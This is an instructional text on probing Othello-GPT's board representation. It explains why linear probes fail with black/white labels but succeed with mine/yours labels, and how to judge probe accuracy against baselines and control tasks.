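The accuracy on the untrained network looks surprisingly high, but answering "empty" every time gets roughly half the squares right, and Li and colleagues suggest that even random weights preserve some information about the moves. The comparison with the trained networks matters more. Training the network on synthetic games raises the linear probe's accuracy by only 5 to 7 points. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by at most 2.5 points on the untrained network, but by 11 to 21 points on the network trained on synthetic games.

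A student who repeats the experiment with absolute labels should see the linear probe's accuracy level off below 80% however long it trains. Nanda and colleagues got about 75% at most layers with the linear probe, a few points below the original result, and up to 98.7% with the nonlinear one. For the untrained network they got 34 to 37%, which is much harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues' 71 to 73%. A probe that always answered "empty" would score higher than 34 to 37%, so students should probably expect something closer to Li and colleagues' figure. The expected accuracy also depends on which network is loaded. likenneth's example command selects the championship version, for which about 90% is a good result and 98% would suggest a mistake.

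The championship version's lower probe accuracy fits with its much smaller training set and more frequent illegal moves. Probe accuracy peaks after layer 4 in this version and after layer 7 in the synthetic version, then falls in both. Baldwin found a similar pattern with linear probes that used relative labels, and suggests that the representation may change as the network computes its final moves.

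Baldwin also tried probes on layers they hadn't been trained on. The probes from the other layers did better on the activations after layer 6 than on those from their own layer. The layer-6 probe matched the early layers' own probes on early activations but did worse on layers 7 and 8. This suggests that the network stores the board in similar directions through much of its depth, and that the early probes score lower mainly because the network's representation of the board is less complete in those layers. Repeating this test as an extra exercise takes little work, since the student only has to apply an existing probe to a different file of activations.

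Accuracy also depends on how long a square has been in its current state. Li and colleagues found that nonlinear probes of moderate size were less accurate just after a square changed, more accurate some moves later, and less accurate again when the square had stayed the same for a long time. They interpret this as a delay in updating the board followed by some forgetting. Probe accuracy alone can't establish either, because a change in how the network stores the information could also cause both drops.

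The probe weights are worth plotting. Li and colleagues took one vector per square from each set of probes, reduced the vectors to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, and drew lines between neighbouring squares. For the trained networks, the plot looks somewhat like a bent Othello board, although nobody gave the probe or the network the layout. This resemblance needs cautious interpretation because the untrained network also produces a jumbled grid, and Li and colleagues think the shape may reflect correlations between neighbouring squares. Baldwin similarly found that the directions for adjacent squares overlap, so a probe for D3 may pick up weak evidence from the surrounding discs as well as from D3 itself.

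### Why the nonlinear conclusion was reasonable

From these results, Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in a way that "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

They had good reasons to think so. They had moved up only one step in complexity, to a type of probe that had worked in earlier studies of language models. The added hidden layer barely helped on the untrained network, so it was clearly not enough to compute the board from whatever traces of the moves random weights leave behind. When they used the probe to edit the trained network's activations, the network's moves changed to fit the edited board. That would be odd if the probe had found something unrelated to the network's own calculations.

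Nanda expected the network to store simpler features linearly and the probe to compute the board from them, but he considered the editing results moderate evidence against this. He also reports a separate discussion between the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the 2022 paper. Olah predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the representation was truly nonlinear.

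Tapken points out that the flaw was in the labels. The linear probe's failure shows only that no weighted sum of the activations separates black, white and empty squares well.

The Neural Mechanics slides use this for a class discussion. They show four probe accuracies, 98% and 79% for the synthetic version and 91% and 76% for the championship version, followed by the question "What is wrong with this?" Most of the students' questions in the slides are about how complex a probe should be.

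### How powerful should a probe be?

A sufficiently powerful probe could recover the board from a network that had never computed it. The moves determine the board, so any activation that preserves all the moves also contains the board, though extracting it may take a lot of computation. Nanda gives an extreme case in which the "probe" is a much more powerful model that reads the moves out of the activation and works out the board from scratch. Its accuracy would be perfect, but the student would learn only that Othello-GPT preserves its input. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) cites the corresponding limit from information theory: no representation can contain more information about a property than the input does. The useful question is how much computation is left for the probe, and measuring information alone can't answer it.

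A linear probe has little capacity to compute the board itself, but it can miss a board that the network does represent. A student who stopped after the first three rows of the table would have concluded, quite wrongly, that training barely improved the network's representation of the board.

Training probes of different sizes can help show whether the network or the probe is computing the board. Li and colleagues trained such a series and found that accuracy rises with the number of hidden units. A student could start with two hidden units per square and keep doubling. If accuracy jumps with only a few units, the network has probably computed most of the board and the probe is combining a few features. If accuracy rises slowly and is still rising at several hundred units, the probe may be computing much of the board itself. No agreed threshold separates the two cases, but accuracy across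 probe sizes is more informative than a single score.

Chowdhury and Bompilwar (2024), in *Probing*, describe another check, which the Neural Mechanics slides credit to John Hewitt. The student trains the same probe again on random labels. The gap between its accuracy on real and random labels is its selectivity. A probe that does well on both has enough capacity to memorise its data, so its score on the real labels is weak evidence. This check detects memorisation, but it doesn't address Nanda's worry. A probe that computed the board from the moves would fail on random labels, since there is no rule to compute, and so would appear highly selective.

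The untrained network is a better control here, though an incomplete one. It shows that the 2022 probe could not compute the board from randomly mixed traces of the moves. But a trained network might provide a few features from which a disc's colour follows in one step, and the same small probe could then do that step itself.

Linear probes also make follow-up tests simpler. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes training a linear probe for each square on 50,000 games and reports 99.4% accuracy on 10,000 others. The researchers then removed the probe's two directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, which reached only 33% accuracy. They take this to mean that the network holds no second copy of the board that a linear probe could find. The 33% is oddly low, because always guessing the most common content would score higher,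 unless the score gives equal weight to all three contents. The test is straightforward to set up because a linear probe gives the student two fixed directions to remove. A nonlinear probe has no such pair, since the activation entries that matter can change from one position to the next.

Nanda later suspected that the nonlinear probe had itself been computing whether a disc was black or white from two features that Othello-GPT stores linearly: which colour is to move, and whether the disc belongs to that player. Combining these features is the same problem as deciding whether $a$ and $b$ differ.

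## Why the board looked nonlinear and became linear when coded by player

Nanda found the fault in the black and white labels by studying a single neuron. He first considered taking apart one of the nonlinear probes from 2022, but that looked laborious, so he searched the network itself for parts whose function he could work out. He got his main results in about 20 hours over two and a half days, though the write-up took much longer.

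### A neuron that responded to both colours

Nanda took the first 30 moves of a game and changed only the last one, which made C1 (C0 in his zero-based numbering) illegal instead of legal. He ran both versions and copied activations from the original run into the altered one, one component at a time, to see which restored the network's score for C1. Copying a single neuron in the sixth layer's MLP restored about 75% of the difference. In TransformerLens notation this neuron is L5N1393, neuron 1393 of layer 5, counting layers from zero.

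To see what activates this neuron, Nanda ran 50 games through the network and picked the 30 positions where its activation was highest. Some had a black disc on D2 and a white one on E3, and others had the reverse. He also noticed that some neurons were active on every other move, but on odd moves in some games and even moves in others. The pattern became clear when he reversed the colours on alternate moves. D2 then held the opponent's disc and E3 held a disc of the player to move.

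This is one case of the flanking condition. C1, D2 and E3 lie next to each other on a diagonal, so a player with a disc on E3 can play on an empty C1 if the opponent has D2. The neuron raises the network's score for C1 in exactly this situation. It follows the same rule on every turn if discs are labeled as the current player's or the opponent's, whereas labeling them black or white gives opposite rules for black's and white's turns.

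A student can repeat this step by averaging the 30 boards twice, first with black as +1 and white as −1, then with the opponent's discs as +1 and the current player's as −1. D2 and E3 should be pale on the first heatmap and have strong, opposite colours on the second. A pale square has an average near zero, which can mean either that it is usually empty or that it holds each kind of disc equally often. A third heatmap of how often each square is filled can be used to distinguish these cases.

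### Separate probes for black's turns and white's turns

Nanda now suspected that the linear probes had failed because the players take turns. He skipped the more cautious step of checking more neurons and went straight to training new probes. He had never trained one before and mostly guessed the settings. He kept the labels black, white and empty and changed only the positions. He trained one probe on positions with black to move, another on positions with white to move, and a third on both.

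All three used the residual stream after the seventh layer. He had four million games, far more than he thinks necessary, and left out the first five and last five moves of each, where the network's activations are unusual. At the first move, the residual stream vector is about 20 times as long as at any other move. Leaving these moves out made the task somewhat easier than the original, so a student who includes them will probably get slightly lower accuracy.

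The probes for one side's turns were almost perfect. The black-to-move probe also worked on white's turns once he swapped its answers for black and white, though less well in the corners. To compare the probes, Nanda reduced the three rows of weights for each square to two directions:

$$d_{\text{colour}} = w_{\text{black}} - w_{\text{white}}, \qquad d_{\text{empty}} = w_{\text{empty}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w_{\text{black}} + w_{\text{white}}).$$

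The colour direction for black's turns was nearly the exact negative of the one for white's turns. The probe fails when it trains on all the moves together because the two sets of turns push its colour weights in opposite directions by about the same amount, which leaves the weights close to zero.

A student who repeats the experiment should get a cosine similarity near −1 between the two colour directions and near +1 between the two empty directions, since an empty square is empty whoever is to move. The two sides are easy to mix up in Python. Index 0 is the activation after black's first move, so the slice `[0::2]` selects the positions with white to move.

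Nanda first described the discs as belonging to the "next" and "previous" player, and Olah suggested that "mine" and "theirs" would be clearer. These labels let a single probe train on every move. Nanda realised only afterwards that this design would have been cleaner, and adopted it with colleagues in their 2023 paper. Andrew Lee ran all the experiments for that paper. Wattenberg, the third author, had expected the opposite result.

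In the relative encoding, "mine" usually refers to the player about to move. A student who takes it to mean the player who has just moved will get the same accuracy, because this only swaps two labels everywhere, but will later edit every disc the wrong way round. Nanda and colleagues count black as "mine" at odd timesteps, which matches the usual convention only if the first timestep is number 0. Code that swaps the labels on every move fails when a player passes, so it is safer to read whose turn it is from the Othello program.

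### Why a weighted sum cannot recover the colour

The opening E3, D3, C4 shows how differently the two encodings behave.

| After | To move | D4 | E3 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black E3 | White | black, yours | black, yours | white, mine |
| White D3 | Black | white, yours | black, mine | white, yours |
| Black C4 | White | black, yours | black, yours | white, mine |

D4 changes colour on every move but is always "yours", while E3 stays black but its relative label changes every time. Relative labels therefore change no less often than absolute ones. They help because they let the network use a single set of rules for both players, since the legal moves would stay the same if every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other side.

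The two encodings differ by a factor of +1 or −1 that depends on whose turn it is. For a filled square, let $c$ be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let $t$ be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Let $m$ be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("yours"). Then $c = m \times t$.

| Disc belongs to | To move | $m$ | $t$ | $c = mt$ | $\lvert m+t\rvert - 1$ |
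|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Player to move | White | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Opponent | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Opponent | White | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Suppose the activation contains $m$ and $t$ as linear features and the probe computes a weighted sum $s = \alpha m + \beta t + \gamma$. The scores for the two black cases add up to $2\gamma$, and so do the scores for the two white cases, so the black scores can't both be positive while the white scores are both negative. This is the same obstacle as with $a$ and $b$ earlier, and the function is called exclusive or.

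The probe could still classify three of the four cases correctly, for example by using the sign of $m + t - 1$. But training minimises the log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. When the four cases are equally common, the loss is lowest at $\alpha = \beta = \gamma = 0$, where the probe gives black and white a probability of one half each. The probe therefore learns nothing about colour, even though both of the features that determine it are present.

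Whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is, so a linear black-and-white probe can still learn it, and a student can use this to predict the probe's accuracy. Over the 59 positions of a full game, an average of 34 squares are filled and 30 are empty. A probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc gets 30 + 17 = 47 of the 64 squares right, or 73.4%, close to the roughly 75% that linear probes reach in practice. The loss should level off near 0.37, which is $\log 2$ times the share of filled squares. Garg later found that a black-and-white probe gets no information from the activations beyond which discs the players have placed on which squares.

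Students can see this by measuring the probe's accuracy separately on empty squares and on discs. The probe should classify nearly all the empty squares correctly, and about half of the discs. A student who takes the overall score of 75% to mean that the probe is somewhat inaccurate everywhere will look for the problem in the wrong place.

The last column of the table above shows how a hidden layer solves the problem. When $m$ and $t$ agree, $|m+t|$ is 2, and when they differ it is 0, so subtracting 1 gives the colour. An absolute value needs only two ReLU units:

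$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(m+t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m-t) - 1.$$

If an empty square is coded as $m = 0$, the formula gives 0, which is between the values for white and black, so the same two units can distinguish all three cases. The constant −1 requires a bias term in the output layer, which PyTorch includes by default. Without a bias term, the probe can use four units to compute $\tfrac{1}{2}(|m+t| - |m-t|)$ instead.

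This also explains why a hidden layer barely helped on the untrained network. Random weights can preserve whose turn it is, since that follows from the move number, but they don't compute who owns each disc after a series of flips. The hidden units therefore have no $m$ to combine with $t$.

Nanda suspected that the 2022 probes worked this way. A student could test this by training a nonlinear probe with only two hidden units per square on the black and white labels. If the explanation is right, accuracy should rise from about 75% to near that of the full nonlinear probe. A failure would be harder to interpret, because training often gets stuck with so few ReLU units. A unit that outputs zero for every example receives no gradient, so it is worth trying several random starting points.

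### Accuracy by layer, and a second measurement at Harvard

Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes with both encodings and nonlinear probes with only the absolute one. In *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang also compared the two encodings, using linear probes on an eight-layer network they had trained themselves. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe classified correctly, with the Harvard figures marked.

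| Layer | Linear, black/white | Linear, black/white (Harvard) | Nonlinear, black/white | Linear, mine/yours | Linear, mine/yours (Harvard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 62.2 | – | 63.4 | – | – |
| 1 | 74.8 | 75.7 | 88.6 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 75.8 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 75.7 | 96.3 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 75.7 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 75.6 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
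| 6 | 74.8 | 75.4 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| 8 | – | 74.9 | – | 99.5 | 99.5 |

The mine/yours figures from Nanda and colleagues start one layer later here than in their paper, which gives 90.9% for the embedding. The paper's layers are almost certainly mislabelled, because the embedding contains only the latest move and its place in the game, and no probe could read nine tenths of the board from that. After this shift, the figures also agree with the Harvard ones to within 0.1 points throughout. A student who took the paper's table as printed would conclude that the network represents most of the board before its first layer has run.

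At its best layer, the linear probe with relative labels gets about one square wrong in every four boards. With black and white labels, it gets 16 squares wrong per board. With relative labels, the linear probe also beats the nonlinear probe by 0.7 to 2.3 points at every layer with figures for both, although it has far fewer weights. The nonlinear probe has to learn the exclusive or for each square, which the relative labels already account for.

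The Harvard result is more a replication than an independent discovery. Chiu and colleagues write that Nanda's blog post came first and directly influenced their investigation. Unlike Nanda, they trained a single probe on all moves with relative labels, but they describe the two approaches as equivalent. Their later workshop paper, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, gives Nanda less credit. It says he showed that a linear encoding was possible but "without an interpretable representation", although his post had already described the discs as "mine" and "theirs". The replication is still useful because the relative encoding worked equally well in a separately trained network.

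It is unclear whether the project began as coursework. The three authors were at Harvard and call their text a project report, but they don't name a course. The shorter version appeared at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop.

Both versions say that white moves first, contrary to the normal rule. This doesn't affect the relative labels as long as the program swaps the colours throughout, including those of the starting discs. A student who combines labels from either version with another program's black and white boards could get every colour wrong.

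*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* also reports that over 99% of the attention heads in the third and fourth layers attend mostly to the earlier moves of one side, either the player to move or the opponent. This evidence is valuable because students can see it without choosing any labels, just by plotting a head's attention weights for one game and looking for stripes that alternate from move to move. Nanda had noticed similar heads early on, before he understood what they meant.

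Chiu and colleagues then trained smaller networks. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, made legal moves 94.9% of the time. Linear probes on the one-layer networks were about as accurate as those on the first layer of the eight-layer network, getting around six squares wrong per board. But when the researchers edited a one-layer network's representation of the board, its moves did not change as predicted. They suggest that such a network may succeed by memorisation, without relying on its board representation.

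That conclusion seems too strong. In a one-layer network, an edit after the only layer can affect only the unembedding, which is a single linear step. A move's legality depends on combinations of squares, which a linear step can't recompute from an edited disc. The deeper networks also responded very little to edits in their last two layers. Chiu and colleagues themselves think the probe's position probably explains the failure. A fairer test would edit the activation between the attention heads and the MLP, where the network can still use the change.

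### What the episode says about linear representations

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks store features as directions in activation space. Nanda regards the Othello result as moderate evidence for it. The 2022 experiments had looked like a counterexample, but the hypothesis suggested that the network used a simpler set of features. Later work found those features. The result had been uncertain beforehand, since well-informed people had made opposite predictions.

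The original finding that Othello-GPT does not represent black and white linearly still stands, and Nanda and colleagues write that their results add to the 2022 paper without contradicting it. The mistake was to conclude from the failure of linear probes on these labels that the network represents the board nonlinearly. Saying that the board "turned out to be linear" is therefore slightly misleading unless one specifies which labels were used.

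If supporters of the linear hypothesis could choose any new labels whenever a linear probe did badly, the hypothesis could never fail. They could take a random weighted sum of the activations and label each position by its sign, and a linear probe would read the new label perfectly. The relative encoding is a much smaller change. It swaps two labels according to whose turn it is, on all 64 squares at once, so it adds no information about any particular disc, and nobody fitted it to the activations square by square. It is hard to explain how such a simple rule could raise probe accuracy from 75% to over 99% unless the network itself represents discs by ownership.

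It is harder to decide which labels are natural. Nanda and colleagues give an example from Wattenberg, in which a network that calculates gravity has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of distance squared, which is the quantity in Newton's law. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

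A researcher can narrow the choice of labels by looking at the calculation that uses the feature. Newton's law of gravitation divides by the squared distance, and Othello's flanking rule is the same for both players only when discs are labeled "mine" and "yours". Both rules are already known, but with a language model, a researcher usually has neither the rule nor a complete list of sensible labels to try, so a failed linear probe leaves more explanations open.

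*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the linear board suggests the network has organised the game in a format people can understand, because the format matches a human player's view. Nanda found the same format alien and unintuitive at first. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a player thinks about their own discs and the opponent's, while someone writing an Othello program or watching a match is more likely to think of the discs as black and white. The researchers who chose the labels were in the latter position.

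Adding the directions a linear probe finds to the network's activations changes its moves as predicted. This is good evidence that the network uses those directions, which the probe's success alone doesn't prove.

How far this extends to language models is less certain. Nanda points out that Othello is much simpler than language and that the network probably has more parameters than it needs, whereas language models always have too few. At two directions per square, the board takes up 128 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions. Othello-GPT can devote this much space to the board because it has only one task and the board helps with almost every prediction. A language model has many more things to represent and may have to store some of them in a less convenient form.

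### Shared structure across the 64 squares

The ordinary linear probe has 192 sets of weights, three for each square, and nothing connects the weights for "mine on D3" with those for "mine on D4" or "yours on D3". A network could store the board in random directions, and linear probes could still read it perfectly.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for connections with a different kind of probe. It learns one vector $r_s$ for each square, one vector $f_k$ for each of the three contents, and a linear map $M$ that turns the activation $x$ into a matrix $B$. The score for content $k$ on square $s$ is

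$$\ell_{s,k} = r_s^{\top} B\, f_k, \qquad B = M(x).$$

The probe uses the same vector for a square whatever its content, and the same vector for a content on every square. It reaches 99% accuracy with 52 entries in each square vector $r_s$ and two in each content vector $f_k$, which makes the matrix $B$ 52 × 2; one entry per content vector is not enough. When Lee and colleagues plotted the content vectors, one axis separated empty from filled squares and the other separated the current player's discs from the opponent's, much like Nanda's two directions.

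This probe has 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. The real saving is smaller, because one of the linear probe's three rows for each square is redundant, and without it the linear probe would have 65,536 weights. A square vector with 64 entries would save nothing, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their probe is then only the linear probe written in a different form. The result is interesting because the probe also works with fewer than 64 entries.

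To check whether any compression would do equally well, they also compressed the trained linear probe, using singular value decomposition to keep only its most important directions. With 80 directions, which needs about as many weights as the new probe, accuracy fell to 85%. Getting back to 99% took 120 directions and about 50% more weights. This comparison probably favours the new probe, because they trained it in compressed form but compressed the linear probe only after training. A linear probe trained with the same limit would be a better baseline.

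The square vectors resemble the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors are also its neighbours on the board, and most of the others lie on the same row, column or diagonal. Across all pairs of squares, row and column distances explain 54% of the variation in how similar the vectors are.

The resemblance to a board comes partly from which positions occur in Othello, but the network's activations add a good deal to it. Lee and colleagues trained a control probe on real positions, with random vectors in place of the network's activations, and the distances still explained 24%. On boards with randomly coloured squares, they explained only 3%. These controls make the earlier plots of probe weights, with their bent grid, somewhat more convincing.

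Students can look for the same pattern without training the new probe. They take an ordinary linear probe with relative labels, subtract the "yours" weights from the "mine" weights for each square, and compute the cosine similarity between D3's vector and each of the other 63. On a heatmap of the board, the squares around D3 should generally stand out. Comparing the "mine" weights directly would be a mistake, because they can contain an arbitrary offset that the subtraction removes.

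None of this shows that Othello-GPT multiplies square vectors by content vectors internally, and Lee and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that it does. They also note that researchers have to know which structure to look for before training such a probe. Squares and contents are an obvious choice in Othello, but black and white once seemed obvious too. Lee and colleagues add to the linear result by showing that a set of separate directions can be an incomplete description of how a network organises what it stores, even when each direction is perfectly readable.

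### Letting students fail first or giving them the labels

A teacher can begin with black and white labels and let the linear probe fail, or explain the relative encoding at the start. The two approaches take similar computing time and differ mainly in how much of the lesson is spent understanding the failure.

If students start with black and white labels, they should first train linear probes for every layer and see that accuracy stays near 75%. When they then train nonlinear probes, accuracy rises by ten points between the first and sixth layers. The layers are evidently building up information about the board that the linear probes miss with these labels. Many students will conclude, as Li and colleagues did, that the representation is nonlinear, and at this stage the teacher should let them write that down with their reasons.

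Few students are likely to find the explanation unaided. The original researchers missed it, and Nanda found it by studying a neuron, without first ruling out any problems with the probes. A good first hint is to split the accuracy by what each square contains, which shows that only the colours are wrong. The teacher can then ask students to train the linear probe on half of the positions and let them choose which half. The early moves or a random half won't help much, but alternate moves should raise the accuracy to nearly 100%. Since the probe improves with less data, students can rule out the explanation that the first probe needed more training.

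This approach shows students that a probe's failure depends on the labels as well as the network. They also revise a conclusion they wrote themselves, and their own mistake is harder to dismiss than somebody else's. The approach takes time, and some students will spend much of it checking correct code for bugs. It helps to tell them in advance to expect about 75% accuracy.

Students who get the relative labels at the start can see more clearly how the board representation develops through the network, as their linear probe's accuracy rises from about 91% after the first layer to over 99% after the fifth. They also have time left to edit discs or examine neurons such as L5N1393, whose role makes sense only with these labels. But they can easily overlook how much the 99% depends on the choice of labels.

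A prediction exercise partly fixes this. Once students have a working probe, the teacher gives them $c = mt$ and asks what accuracy the same probe would reach with black and white labels. They have to recognise that the probe can still find the empty squares, then use the average number of empty squares to arrive at about 73%. Then they change the labels and check their prediction with one more training run. The exercise tests whether they have understood the algebra, but it doesn't give them practice at suspecting the labels without being prompted.

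For a single session on editing the board, it makes sense to give students the labels and add the prediction exercise. In a longer course that goes on to language models, letting students fail first is worth the extra time. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting our preconceptions onto a network. Students who later probe a language model for honesty or intent will have to choose the labels themselves, with no equivalent of the Othello program to provide the true state.

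## Judging probe accuracy against baselines

The linear probe's 75% accuracy with black and white labels comes almost entirely from recognising empty squares. To interpret any probe score, a student has to know how accurate a much simpler method would be on the same positions. In Othello, students can work out some of these comparisons by hand.

### What a probe scores without knowing any colours

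An average board is 46.9% empty, so a probe that spots every empty square and tosses a coin for the colour of each disc scores 73.4% over a full game. Its score at any one point in the game can be very different. After move $n$ there are $n+4$ discs and $60-n$ empty squares, and its expected accuracy is

$$A(n) = \frac{(60-n) + \tfrac{1}{2}(n+4)}{64} = \frac{124-n}{128}.$$

We can safely assume that the probe can spot empty squares, because Nanda and colleagues could tell them from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy right after the first layer's attention heads. The linear black-and-white scores stay at about 75% from the first layer to the last because the probe already has almost everything it can use by that point. The extra point or two above 73.4% probably comes from squares where one colour is more common than the other.

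The formula gives 96.1% after the first move and 50.8% after the 59th, so the baseline depends heavily on which positions are tested. A probe with no information about colour scores 88.7% on the first 20 positions and 58.2% on the last 20. Leaving out the same number of moves at each end, as Nanda did, doesn't change the average.

An even simpler method is to answer "empty" every time. Li and colleagues give two figures for this, 52.95% in the main text and "a 47% error rate" in a footnote. The arithmetic shows that the error rate is about 53% and the accuracy about 47%. Nanda and colleagues used a better baseline, which predicts each square's most common content at each move number in 60,000 training games. It scores 61.8%, less than the coin-tossing probe, because it has no information about which squares are filled in the current game.

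### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Anyone who has seen the list of moves also knows who played on each square, which is a useful clue to its colour. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg proposes a general way to take such clues into account. The researcher chooses a restricted description of the input and trains ordinary classifiers on it, without using the network at all. The accuracy they reach is the floor. The ceiling is the best accuracy possible from the full input, and the headroom is the distance between the two. The probe's score then becomes the share of the headroom it recovers:

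$$U = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

Garg defines these quantities with $R^2$, the share of variance explained, but uses accuracy instead when the target is a category, such as the contents of a square. For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, since the moves determine the board. If a probe scores below the floor, which is possible, $U$ is negative and the score is no evidence that the probe has found anything beyond the restricted description.

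Garg uses three descriptions of an Othello game. The first contains only the square's position and the move number. The second adds whether either player played on the square in the last four moves, which player did, and how far the square is from the latest move. The third adds whether anyone has ever played there, who, and how long ago. None of them includes flips, so the third amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. After E3, D3, C4, that board is wrong only at E4, which it shows as white although black has captured it. D4 is correct because it has flipped twice.

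Garg then tested the released Othello-GPT on eight positions from each of 1,000 new random games. With black and white labels, the linear probe scored 74.5% and the nonlinear one 89.2%. With relative labels, they scored 98.6% and 98.5%. The table lists the accuracy of each floor, then the percentage of the gap between that floor and 100% that each probe closed.

| The floor's description contains | Floor, black/white | Linear | Nonlinear | Floor, mine/yours | Linear | Nonlinear |
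|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 62 | 33 | 72 | 62 | 96 | 96 |
| Also the last four moves | 66 | 24 | 68 | 66 | 96 | 95 |
| Also who played where, and when | 80 | −30 | 45 | 81 | 92 | 92 |

The first baseline agrees with Nanda and colleagues' 61.8%, which uses the same information. The third baseline is the most informative. Its classifier gets about 64% of the discs right, since many discs still have their original colour or have flipped back to it. The linear black-and-white probe does little better than chance on the discs, because a weighted sum can't combine ownership with whose turn it is. It therefore scores below the third baseline, which never computes a flip. With relative labels, the same kind of probe reaches 98.6%, while who placed each disc accounts for only 81%. Most of the remaining 19 points depend on flips, and the probe recovers 92% of those points.

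The −30 figure exaggerates the linear probe's failure. The 80% floor comes from boosted decision trees, which can combine features in ways that a linear probe can't. With only linear classifiers, Garg's floor is 76.2% and the probe's share of the headroom is −7%. The probe still falls below the floor, but by less than two points.

A probe that scores below the floor could still be using information that the description lacks. To check, Garg trained linear probes on the third description alone and then on the description plus the activations. With black and white labels, adding the activations changed the accuracy from 76.8% to 76.7%. With relative labels, it rose from 80.8% to 98.9%. This is convincing evidence that, when the labels are black and white, a linear probe gets nothing from the activations beyond what the description already provides.

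The 45% for the nonlinear black-and-white probe is much less reliable. Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square and describes the accuracies as lower bounds. Nanda and colleagues used millions of games and reached 98.7% with the same labels, which would recover about 93% of the headroom above the same floor. Garg's low figure therefore seems to come mostly from too little training data. The linear relative probe lost only about one point with so few positions, so it is the safer choice for a class with limited time.

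The floor also depends on what the researcher includes in the description. Garg notes that a rough rule for flips would raise it. Students could try this by adding to the description which player moved on each of the eight neighbouring squares. If the floor rose to 95%, a score of 98.6% would recover only 72% of the headroom.

Students should calculate $U$ over whole games, because the baseline makes few errors in the opening. After E3, D3, C4, a baseline that places discs but never flips them gets one square wrong, so a probe that gets two squares wrong would score −100%.

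Garg's results for language models show why a probe can't be judged by its accuracy alone. A published probe predicts a user's age from the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat with 98% accuracy, nearly the same as the best Othello probes. But a classifier that uses only the wording of the conversation also reaches 98%, so the probe's accuracy is not evidence that it found something in the network, though it may have.

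### Scoring the discs alone, move by move

Students can estimate a probe's accuracy on discs from its overall accuracy $A$. If 46.9% of squares are empty and the probe reads all of them correctly, its accuracy on discs is $(A - 0.469)/0.531$. Garg's three main scores of 74.5%, 89.2% and 98.6% then become roughly 52%, 80% and 97%. The overall scores are higher because they include the empty squares, which are easier to read.

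A probe can score below 50% on discs without being worse than chance at telling the colours apart, because it can also answer "empty" for a filled square. Garg's first baseline gets only 39% of the discs right because its classifier often fails to detect that a square is filled.

Rare labels cause a similar problem. Nanda and colleagues also trained a probe to detect which discs had just flipped. If a move flips three discs, a probe that predicts "not flipped" everywhere gets 61 of 64 squares right, or 95%. They therefore report the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted flips that are real with the share of real flips that the probe detects. A probe that never predicts a flip gets an F1 of zero.

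Plotting accuracy by move number can reveal a weakness that the average hides. Nanda and colleagues found that their relative probes became less accurate near the end of the game. They couldn't tell whether the network computes the board less accurately there or doesn't need all of it to choose a legal move. Part of such a decline can come from the board filling up. A probe that got every empty square and 97% of the discs right throughout the game would still fall from 99.8% overall after the first move to 97.0% after the 59th. Plotting accuracy on the discs alone removes this effect.

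### Control tasks with random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy on real labels with its accuracy on random ones. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in a vocabulary a random part of speech and used the same one wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the one for each word. The table shows probe accuracy on real and random labels, using activations from ELMo, an early language model.

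| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The real scores are almost identical, but the large nonlinear probe could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer to ten units barely reduced real accuracy. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank a model's layers differently. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second layer had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. A student who ranks Othello-GPT's layers by small differences in accuracy could likewise favour a less selective layer.

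Othello has no words, so students have to choose what to attach the random labels to. The labels have to depend on something that recurs. If students draw a new label for every position, no probe can predict the labels in unseen games, and every probe will appear perfectly selective. The latest move recurs, but it is a poor choice. Suppose students assign a random content for D3 to each of the 60 possible moves. The residual stream contains the latest move almost directly, and its 512 entries are more than enough for a linear probe to fit 60 arbitrary answers. Even that probe would probably score close to 100%, and the student would wrongly dismiss it as merely memorising labels.

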